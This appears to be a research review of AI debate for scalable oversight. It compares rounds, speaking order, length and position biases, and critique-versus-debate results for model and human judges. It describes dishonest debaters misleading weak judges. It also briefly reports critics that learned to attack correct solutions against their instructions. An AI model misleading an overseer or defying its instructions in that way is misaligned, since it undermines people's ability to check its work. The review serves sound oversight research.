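| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

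Debate helped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 when they began with a true belief and hurt them when they began with a false one. The two effects nearly cancelled, so Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8%. When they began with a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 23 of its 26 right verdicts and corrected only 13 of its 172 wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 changed 28 of its 33 right verdicts and corrected 6 of its 165 wrong ones.

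Neither of the changes in the table for Claude Sonnet 4 is individually significant, but both of GPT-5.2's are (p < 0.001). The pattern recurred when Carro and colleagues assembled panels of judges, who each read the debate and answered alone before any discussion. Across the seven panel experiments, accuracy rose by 4.0 to 7.9 points for judges with true beliefs and fell by 1.7 to 12.6 points for judges with false beliefs. Most of these changes were not significant after correction for the number of tests, but each group's accuracy moved in the same direction in every experiment.

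The other three models in the table improved from either starting point, so this result doesn't hold for model judges in general. It also doesn't show that the dishonest debater persuaded any judge. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general belief behind its statement. In the aviation debate, the dishonest debater says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That line shows a judge instructed to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist which policy statement fits that belief, in case it missed the connection before. Its right answers before the debate may have been failures to stay in its role, which the debate helped it correct.

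The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how models follow instructions rather than how they revise beliefs. When GPT-5.2 had no assigned belief, the same debates changed almost none of its right answers to wrong ones, which supports this reading.

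Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result from assigning beliefs to model judges. They gave the judges detailed human profiles, including views on COVID-19, and had them judge three-round debates about the disease. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a profile and 70.1% for human judges.

The assigned beliefs also distorted the judges' confidence. After the debate but before any discussion, judges in Carro and colleagues' panels were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that didn't. Judges with a false belief were thus less confident when they were right. A rule that ended the debate once such a judge was confident enough would tend to end it on the wrong answer.

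### Changes from one round to the next

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives a finer record of how accuracy changes with debate length. It describes an automated judge of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. The judge is built on the small model Qwen3-14B and reaches its verdict after an adversarial exchange. The paper measures accuracy with κ, which counts agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

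| Rounds | κ | Change from one round fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | – |
| 1 | 0.696 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.714 | +0.019 |
| 3 | 0.733 | +0.019 |
| 4 | 0.726 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.722 | −0.004 |

About three quarters of the improvement came with the first round. Rounds two and three added a little more, and the slight decline afterwards may be noise. The first round more than doubled the cost of a verdict, from $0.000124 to $0.000287, while a second round raised it by only a quarter. Extra rounds were worth having here, unlike in Khan and colleagues' test, although the task is quite different. The judge sees the whole exchange with the tested model and decides whether it is harmful, rather than working out what a hidden text says.

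In most research on "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote or settle on a joint answer. Unlike in two-sided debate, no separate judge decides between them, and the models usually don't have to defend assigned answers. A model in this setting may change its answer to match the majority, whereas the judge of a two-sided debate has no majority to follow.

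Carro and colleagues' judges moved towards their assigned beliefs when they read the debate alone, then towards one another when they discussed it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading the debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges assigned a true belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those assigned a false one. After discussion, accuracy fell to 84.7% in the first group and rose to 15.3% in the second. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority.

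Results on the number of rounds in multi-agent debate are therefore only loosely relevant, but they don't favour long exchanges either. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tried one to five rounds of feedback between two models and got its best final accuracy, 79.7%, after one. In longer exchanges, one model sometimes got stuck in a loop. *L-MAD* (2026) found that accuracy on legal reasoning declined gradually as discussion went on, while adding models helped modestly. Carro and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found that going beyond four rounds made little difference, and Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), who found that more rounds made performance worse.

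Large gains in such experiments can come from how researchers record verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) paired model judges that rebutted each other for up to three rounds. When the tiny Qwen3-1.7B worked with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded a vote for option A whenever it could not read a judge's first answer, and it did not log how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain could therefore come from the software reading later answers correctly. Pairs of models from the same family, or pairs of strong models, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

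A model can also change its verdict just because it is asked to answer again. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed a panel of models that checked candidate answers over four rounds. Round one accounted for 93% of the total drop in disagreement, and across all rounds 96.3% of changed votes moved towards the majority view the models had been shown. Accuracy barely changed, so the panel ended up agreeing on its mistakes. In a separate condition, the models reconsidered without seeing any other model's vote or argument, and this alone produced about 80% of the first-round rise in agreement.

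This complicates any comparison of verdicts before and after a debate. Some of the corrected and spoiled verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment might have changed even without a debate, if the judge had answered twice. Parrish and colleagues' human judges similarly improved on a second look without reading any counter-arguments. To isolate a rebuttal's effect on a model's verdict, an experiment would have to question the judge after every round and compare its answers with those of a judge that answers equally often but reads nothing new.

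## Speaking order, the last word and length limits

Adding a round to a debate also adds words and quotations, changes what the debaters have seen when they write, and can change who speaks last. A comparison of one round with three can't hold both the total length and the length of each speech constant. Khan and colleagues capped each speech at 150 words, so one round came to at most 300 words and three rounds to at most 900. Allowing each debater a single speech of 450 words would have raised the one-round limit to 900, but those speeches would have been longer than the ones in the three-round debate.

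### Which speeches go unanswered

In a simultaneous debate, the last speech on each side goes unanswered, however many rounds there are, so either debater can save a misleading quotation for the end. In a sequential debate, only the second speaker can do this, because the second speaker answers everything the first one says. The sequential format leaves fewer claims unanswered but gives one side an advantage.

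The advantage of speaking second helps the judge when the honest debater goes second and hurts when the dishonest debater does. If researchers assign the order at random, the two effects can cancel out in the judge's average accuracy, even when the order decided many verdicts.

In Michael and colleagues' debates, debater B had the last word whenever the debate went beyond the simultaneous openings, and debater A could reply only if the judge accepted a penalty for another round.

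Banning new evidence from the final speech can reduce the advantage of speaking last. Liu and colleagues let debaters reinterpret earlier evidence in their rebuttals but not add any. This stops debaters from introducing evidence their opponents have no chance to answer, but it can also keep out the evidence that would settle the question. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater won by quoting a new passage about the stolen car in the final round.

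### What a required reply can reveal

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied how a listener with time for only two arguments should run a debate. In one example, two people disagree about which of two TV channels has the better weekday programmes. An expert has written a report for each of the five days, naming the better channel that day. The model treats the five reports as equally important, so the better channel is the one that wins at least three days.

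Suppose Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both know all five reports, and the listener knows none. Each debater can show a report that favours their own channel, and neither can lie. If each shows one report and the listener counts them, the debate almost always ends in a tie.

Under Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule, Alice speaks first and Bob's reply depends on what she says. In the TV example, Bob wins only if he shows a report from the right-hand column.

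| Alice shows a report for | Bob must show a report for |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If channel A is better on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, Alice shows Tuesday's report. To answer her, Bob needs Wednesday's or Friday's report, but neither favours him. Whatever he shows instead, the listener can infer that channel A also won on those two days, so two speeches reveal the results for at least three days.

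The rule gives the wrong result for three of the 32 possible combinations of reports. If channel A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, Alice wins wrongly by showing Monday's report, because Bob cannot answer with Tuesday's. She also wins wrongly if channel A is better only on Wednesday and Thursday. If it is better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, she loses wrongly because Bob has an answer to each of those reports.

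If Alice and Bob have to speak simultaneously, even the best rule makes five mistakes on average across the 32 combinations. Bob cannot choose a reply to fit Alice's report, so in ten combinations both have to guess, and the wrong side wins half the time. Letting Alice speak alone works better. She has to show two reports, either both from Monday to Wednesday or both from Thursday and Friday. She can always do this with three good days, but in four combinations she can also do it with only two, so the listener makes four mistakes. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, the listener is right 90.6% of the time with a reply, 87.5% with one speaker and 84.4% with simultaneous speeches.

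The benefit of a reply depends on the listener knowing what a missing answer means. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered a simpler rule for a debate about five cities. A speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. Under this rule the listener makes seven mistakes, more than when only one person speaks. People seem to have some intuition for relevant replies. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, 69% chose Wednesday's, although both reports carried the same weight.

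AI debaters can make false claims, which helps in this model. Alice could claim that channel A was better on three specific days, and Bob would win if he could show that channel B was better on one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that this debate never produces the wrong result, although the listener sees at most one report. It works because Bob knows which claim is false and can prove it. With the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, Bob doesn't know which claim is false, and a hidden text that the debaters can quote selectively weakens his ability to prove a claim false.

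### Order and replies with human audiences

*Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia article, describes psychology experiments from the 1950s on whether audiences favour the first or the last speaker. Some found an advantage for the first, some for the last, and some for neither.

Miller and Campbell showed in 1959 that timing can determine whether the side presented first or second benefits. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* recounts, they edited the transcript of a trial about a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material formed one block and all the defendant's formed another. People received the two blocks either together or a week apart, and gave their opinions either immediately or a week later. The second block had more influence when the blocks came a week apart and people gave their opinions immediately. The first had more influence when the blocks came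 together and people gave their opinions a week later. The other two combinations produced no clear order effect.

Judges of AI debates usually read both sides in one sitting and decide at once, and Miller and Campbell found no clear order effect with that timing. But the two blocks of material in their experiment did not answer each other, so it tested the effect of order without the advantage of an extra rebuttal.

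Liu and colleagues ran sequential debates about detective stories, and the first speaker won more often despite not having the last word. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 61% of all debates.

However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order. The honest debater spoke first in two and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories. If the honest debater had opened in the two easiest stories, differences between the stories alone could have produced a gap of about 29 points between the two speaking orders. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of order from the strength of the case for each suspect, even with 369 participants.

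There is better evidence that a reply matters when the audience would otherwise hear only one side. In six online experiments with 1,773 people, two psychologists at the University of Erfurt tested replies to a science denier. Five experiments concerned vaccination and one concerned climate change. Participants heard or read the denier's case and then, at random, got no reply, a reply that corrected the facts, a reply that exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, or one that did both. A reply exposing the technique might explain that no medical product can meet a demand for 100% safety.

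Overall, the discussions made attitudes towards vaccination or climate action less favourable by 0.32 standard deviations. The drop was 0.49 standard deviations smaller when someone replied than when nobody did. A reply also reduced the drop in people's intentions to get vaccinated or act on climate change by 0.57 standard deviations. Replies that combined facts with criticism of the technique were longer but had no clear extra benefit.

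The psychologists did not test a debate in which the denier spoke last or answered the reply. The reply was the only speech from the scientific side, so comparing results with and without it is more like comparing debate with consultancy than comparing multi-round with single-turn debate. In five of the six experiments, attitudes or intentions usually still fell even when someone replied, so a rebuttal limited the harm but did not undo it.

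### Longer speeches

Model judges may favour a debater for writing more. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo write arguments with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, then matched these six debaters in a tournament over 291 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, debaters with higher word targets won more often.

Longer arguments can contain more evidence, so some of those wins may have been deserved. The test also measured which debater won, so it gives little evidence about accuracy when both sides write 300 words. In experiments with extra rounds, the greater risk is that one side uses more of its allowance than the other. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words and rejected speeches shorter than 70 or longer than 150, which still allowed one debater to write about twice as much as the other.

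Human judges seemed less sensitive to length. In a preliminary experiment with 32 questions, Khan and colleagues gave them speeches of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters. In another preliminary experiment, debate still outperformed consultancy when the two were matched for total length, so its advantage did not depend on giving judges more to read.

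Liu and colleagues tested padding with 72 human judges. Making one side wordier shifted verdicts towards it by 11.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The wordier side also received an additional supporting reason, so the estimate combines the effects of length and content. The opponent's rebuttal was left unchanged, so the opponent could not criticise the padding. A live opponent might have reduced the effect.

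Length can also affect how well a model understands an argument. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments in online debates with those from a formal method based on how arguments support and attack one another. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments, and their performance depended on where an argument appeared in the debate. Giving them worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the effects of both length and position. However, step-by-step reasoning did not help the judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates, so a prompt that improves the ranking of arguments may not improve verdicts.

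### Position and the last word with model judges

Even in a simultaneous debate, one side's speech has to appear first on the page. Khan and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by showing model judges the same debate twice, with the order of the two sides swapped. The judges sometimes reversed their verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, and human judges reading debates had little.

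A judge's confidence was not a reliable sign of the problem. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was usually lower when swapping changed its verdict, but it was still above 98% in 25% of those cases.

Showing every debate in both orders prevents either side from benefiting overall, but position bias still makes the judge less accurate. Suppose a judge decides 20% of debates purely by position and is right in 80% of the rest. Across both orders, it is right in half of the debates it decides by position, so its overall accuracy is 74% instead of 80%. If longer transcripts make a judge rely more on position, extra rounds will lower its accuracy even when the order is balanced. This could have contributed to GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline in longer debates, though Khan and colleagues did not test whether its position bias grew.

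In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that showing model judges both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy. The judges could still have had a position bias. For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. If each order is equally common, its average accuracy is 70% whether it sees one order per debate or both.

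A stronger model can be more biased by speaking order than a weaker one. When Rahman and colleagues used models to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, speaking order affected GPT-4o more than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. But in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the small open models were the ones that favoured whichever argument appeared first.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for an advantage in speaking last. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion for three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairings of models had 290 sequential debates. In five pairings, the second speaker won well over the roughly 162 debates (56%) needed for a statistically significant advantage. The exception was the pairing of the strongest debater, GPT-o3, with the weakest, Gemini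 2.0 Flash, where the difference in skill may have outweighed the advantage of speaking last.

Speaking last may not explain all of this advantage. Before each sequential debate, one model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. Models often switched sides to suit that judge, which left their opponent to defend the position they had originally favoured. The actual judge did not hold the views described. If the model that chose its side also spoke first, the second speaker would often have had the side that models find more convincing. The judge also had strong preferences of its own, choosing the same side in 86% of repeated sequential debates on a question. Because these questions had no correct answers, the experiment also cannot show how speaking last affects accuracy.

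Carro and colleagues used simultaneous rounds in their 2026 experiments to avoid this bias. Discussions in which models vote on an answer can have the opposite bias. *When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong model in a group with two weak ones and found that the strong model had more influence, and the group's final answer was more accurate, when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last. Unlike debaters with assigned answers, those models could adopt an early speaker's answer.

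### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of extra rounds needs to compare several conditions on the same questions. The design below limits each speech to 150 words, as Khan and colleagues did.

| Condition | Speeches per side | Words per speech | Total words | Debaters see each other's speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short single-turn debate | 1 | 150 | 300 | No |
| Long single-turn debate | 1 | 450 | 900 | No |
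| Independent speeches | 3 | 150 | 900 | No |
| Three-round debate | 3 | 150 | 900 | Yes, from earlier rounds |

Comparing the three-round debate with the short single-turn debate keeps the words per speech constant and measures the full effect of two more rounds, including the extra material. Comparing it with the long single-turn debate keeps the total number of words constant. If the long single-turn debate does just as well, the extra rounds may have helped only by giving the judge more to read. The total quotation limits have to match too, so a debater allowed 250 characters of quotation in each of three speeches should get 750 in one long speech.

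Independent speeches are the control that most closely isolates the effect of the exchange, because the judge reads the same number of speeches of the same length, but neither side has seen the other's case. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes such a control, called double consultancy. Two experts each write a five-turn argument without seeing the other's, and the judge reads them in random order. A debate's advantage over this control would include the effect of deterrence as well as rebuttal, because the independent experts know that nobody will answer them.

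*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compares simultaneous and sequential speaking. It keeps the number of rounds at two and varies whether speakers can see speeches from the current round or only from the previous one. However, its judge model also chooses between two drafts of every speech, so the judge's preferences affect what the speakers say as well as the assessment.

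Researchers can balance the order of a simultaneous debate by showing each transcript twice, once in each order. Swapping the sides in a sequential transcript would put some replies before the speeches they answer, so researchers have to run a new debate in which the other side opens. They should also publish accuracy for each order and the share of verdicts that changed, since an average can hide both.

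If judges give verdicts before and after reading the rebuttals, the test also needs a control group that gives a second verdict without reading them, like the snippets-only judges in the two-turn study. The control judges should get the same amount of time, and could reread the openings while the others read the rebuttals.

The test also needs enough questions to detect a small effect. If two conditions produce different verdicts on 15% of questions, an experiment needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. That is more than three times as many as Khan and colleagues used to compare numbers of rounds, though the HARD subset of QuALITY has enough.

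## A single critique compared with a full exchange

Proposer-critic debate makes it easy to measure the value of having an opponent separately from the value of an exchange, because the critic can respond as soon as the proposer has answered the question. Researchers can ask the judge for a verdict after that first critique or let the two models continue arguing.

Elasky and colleagues built four formats around the same answer.

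| | No further speeches | Two rounds of further speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | Answer only | Consultancy |
| Proposer and critic | Answer and critique | Full debate |

Comparing the two formats on the left shows what an opponent adds, while the two in the bottom row show what the later exchange adds once the judge already has a critique.

### Critiques without replies

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had already used single critiques to help human raters in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people found about 50% more flaws with this help than without it. They warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one. A reply might help a rater tell the two apart, but the researchers did not test this.

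*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained to critique code. The model caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers who typically spent 50 minutes on each task, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues thought a single critique might be substantially weaker than a debate.

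### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 abstract-reasoning puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. In the puzzles, the proposer had to infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid with every cell right. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and decided whether it was correct.

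The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, but neither debater could change position afterwards. In a full debate, both debaters spoke simultaneously in each further round.

Most of the answers were correct, so a judge who accepted all of them would have had fairly high accuracy. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and wrong answers. For correct answers, F1 is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *b* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *c* the number of correct answers it rejects. For wrong answers, F1 is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*), where *d* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

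Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero. A judge who accepts 70 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.78.

The same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), report the results for all four formats in a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge*.

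| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
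| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the larger Qwen pair, the Gemini pair and the Claude pair. A simpler judge prompt reduced debate's lead to 7 points for the larger Qwen pair, because consultancy did better. Debate had no measurable effect with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to 3 or 4 points.

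In the three pairs that gained, the main change was that the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, for example, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate.

A commenter on the post objected that judges score higher on macro-F1 if they divide their verdicts more evenly, so debate might raise the score just by making the judge say "correct" less often. The researchers calculated that this shift alone would have added about 1 point for the larger Qwen pair. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points with that pair and by about 11 with Gemini and Claude.

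### What the rebuttals changed

In the three pairs that gained, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues report the number of verdicts that changed and the change in the error rate, so readers can calculate how many verdicts the rebuttals corrected and how many they made wrong.

| Pair | Debates | Verdicts changed | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
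| Larger Qwen | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Smaller Qwen | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

For the larger Qwen pair, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 0.4 points. This is much stronger evidence against a useful gain than the earlier comparisons of one and three rounds. The puzzle experiments are too small to rule out a gain of a few points with Claude. The balance was most favourable with gpt-oss, but a difference of 11 verdicts could easily be due to chance.

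The rebuttals switched 104 of the smaller Qwen judge's verdicts from rejecting the answer to accepting it, and 28 the other way. They corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong, so the judge accepted more answers but got no better at telling which were correct.

The verdicts in the other pairs agreed so often partly because the debaters had little to argue about. In the three pairs that gained, the critic agreed with the proposer in 70% to 79% of debates. With the larger Qwen pair, the critic and proposer disagreed in about 220 debates, and 36 verdicts changed overall. Rebuttals therefore changed at most 16% of the disputed verdicts, compared with 4% of all verdicts.

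The critic's mistakes also left little for the rebuttals to correct. With the larger Qwen pair, the critic endorsed a wrong answer in 7.2% of debates and attacked a correct one in 3.5%. A judge who had read only the answer and critique made mistakes at similar rates, accepting wrong answers in 7.9% of cases and rejecting correct ones in 3.4%. If these were mostly the same cases, most of the judge's remaining errors were wrong answers that both debaters defended, and more rounds are unlikely to expose those.

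A reply can help when the critic attacks a correct answer, but such attacks were rare. This was especially true on the puzzles, where they occurred in less than 2% of debates. In one of these, the critic worked out the right grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's identical grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row, but the critic repeated the accusation. The rules barred the critic from changing position, so it could not formally withdraw its objection.

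### Judges who check and judges who summarise

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims against the problem, not just summarise them.

The first condition is stricter than it may sound, because a pair's gain depended on whether the critic classified answers better than the judge. In every pair, the debater classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly but solved only 60% to 74% of problems by itself, and this difference did not predict which pairs would gain. The gpt-oss critic classified answers slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

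To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' explanations. It looked for signs of independent work, such as tracing a program or testing a proposed rule. These are the rates among verdicts that turned out to be correct:

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
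| Claude | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges in the last two pairs often stopped checking when a critic was added. Rebuttals roughly doubled their checking rates compared with a critique alone, but their verdicts did not measurably improve. No human verified the reviewer's classifications, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the fall in checking from 67% to 16% with gpt-oss is far too large to be sampling noise.

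One programming problem shows how checking a critic's claim can help a judge find an error. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small for the number of nodes. When the larger Qwen judge saw only the answer, it ran the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. With the critic present, it confirmed the critic's claim that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, then found that the program would accept a total of 3.

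The gpt-oss judge also failed to use a decisive objection from a later speech. A program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out in its last speech. The judge replied to an objection from an earlier speech instead, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Replacing the judge tests the first condition more directly. When Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge the larger Qwen pair's existing transcripts, its macro-F1 from the answer alone was 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the original judge. As the condition predicts, adding a critique helped the stronger judge less, by 4.6 points instead of 18.5. The stronger judge still did no better with the full debate (0.837) than with the critique alone (0.847).

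The second condition is harder to confirm. According to the researchers' post, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how often it identified the right verdict, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made more mistakes on harder questions, so its influence does not explain the whole difference. Even so, the researchers suspect that judges often adopt the critic's verdict. A judge can check and still accept a false conclusion, so a high checking rate does not show that it can resist a misleading critic.

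### How far the result goes

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Even a measure unrelated to the value of debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three pairs that gained above the two that did not. Both proposed conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The pairs that gained also had more capable models. The critic and judge in each pair belonged to the same model family, so they may have missed the same errors.

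*When does debate help a weak judge* adds mathematics problems for three of the pairs. Debate beat consultancy with the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, so it won five of the eight comparisons overall. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. Debate avoided the harm that consultancy caused but did not improve on the answer alone. Removing the rebuttals raised the score for both Qwen pairs and lowered it for gpt-oss, so these results do not show a consistent benefit from rebuttals either.

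Programming problems and grid puzzles also suit a single critique unusually well. One failing input or one wrong cell is enough to prove a solution wrong, and the judge has all the information needed to check it. A dispute over a research plan may depend on several uncertain assumptions that a critic cannot settle in one speech. In debates about a text the judge cannot see, further speeches can supply new quotations, although extra rounds did not help Khan and colleagues' model judges either.

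Even programming problems are hard to assess when their tests are unreliable. In earlier experiments on another problem set, BigCodeBench, debate judges accepted 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when judges saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. They reviewed all 1,140 problems and found possible flaws in 646.

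Most importantly, nobody had trained these critics to win. They could agree with a correct answer, and they had not learned to mislead the judge. One commenter therefore called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic would barely need the judge. The judge, and perhaps the rebuttal, matters more when the critic has an incentive to mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, critics learned to attack correct solutions despite instructions to confirm them, and a rebuttal helped a weakened judge but not the standard one.

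The simultaneous speeches may also have limited the exchange, because the critic wrote its first speech after the critique without seeing the proposer's answer to it. A sequential exchange would have let the debaters pursue a point further in the same number of speeches, but Elasky and colleagues did not test one.

### Selecting from many critiques

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), a paper by Gould, Martin and colleagues from the AI safety research group Arcadia Alignment, found more benefit from rebuttals. Its critics had to attack every answer, and it instead measured whether the judge's scores could be used to pick a correct solution from many candidates. Picking solutions by score imitates one effect of training, which makes high-scoring solutions more common.

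For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to decide immediately whether a solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as a score. They could simulate a stronger proposer by favouring high-scoring solutions, or a stronger critic by favouring critiques that lowered the score. The main experiment used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language, each of which Sonnet 4.6 had solved in one to four of eight attempts.

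| Task | Selecting with the judge alone | Adding critiques | Adding rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy fell as scores rose | Prevented the fall | Raised accuracy further |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Raised accuracy further | Raised accuracy further |
| Lean proofs | Vulnerable to misleading high scores | Reduced the problem | Lowered accuracy |

Selecting stronger critiques made almost no overall difference, with or without rebuttals. On programming problems, it sometimes helped, but only when the critic was able to find an input on which the solution failed. The researchers could have missed small gains, because their estimates became noisier as they selected more strongly.

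Arcadia Alignment compared critiques and rebuttals with giving the proposer extra thinking. Critiques and rebuttals did better on programming and grid puzzles, so their benefit there did not come only from added computation. Extra thinking did better on Lean proofs.

But even without critic selection, each solution's score was an average of the judge's responses to many critiques, which cancelled out some of their individual errors. In a follow-up analysis, this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. The experiment therefore shows the value of repeated criticism more clearly than the value of a single critique.

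Forcing the critic to attack may explain why rebuttals helped here and not in Elasky and colleagues' study. A critic that must object to every solution will raise false objections to correct ones, and the proposer can answer those objections. The judges also differed, since Qwen3.6-35B could not reason before giving its score, but the main conclusions on programming problems held when the researchers let it reason. No experiment has changed only whether the critic may agree with the proposer.

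A reply can mislead the judge even when the critic reaches the right conclusion. In one published example, a program calculated the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a centre joined to two other points, it gave 6. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program, but the critique that convinced the judge said the answer was 4. A proposer who exposed that error might have persuaded the judge to accept the program.

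### The cost of further speeches

Elasky and colleagues estimate the cost of judging each answer, excluding the cost of writing it. Both columns include the critic and the judge.

| Pair | Tokens with one critique | Tokens with full debate | Cost with one critique | Cost with full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 57,200 | 107,900 | $0.76 | $1.55 |
| Gemini | 43,400 | 89,900 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
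| Larger Qwen | 30,600 | 60,300 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Smaller Qwen | 27,600 | 56,300 | $0.012 | $0.033 |
| gpt-oss | 20,700 | 35,600 | $0.002 | $0.003 |

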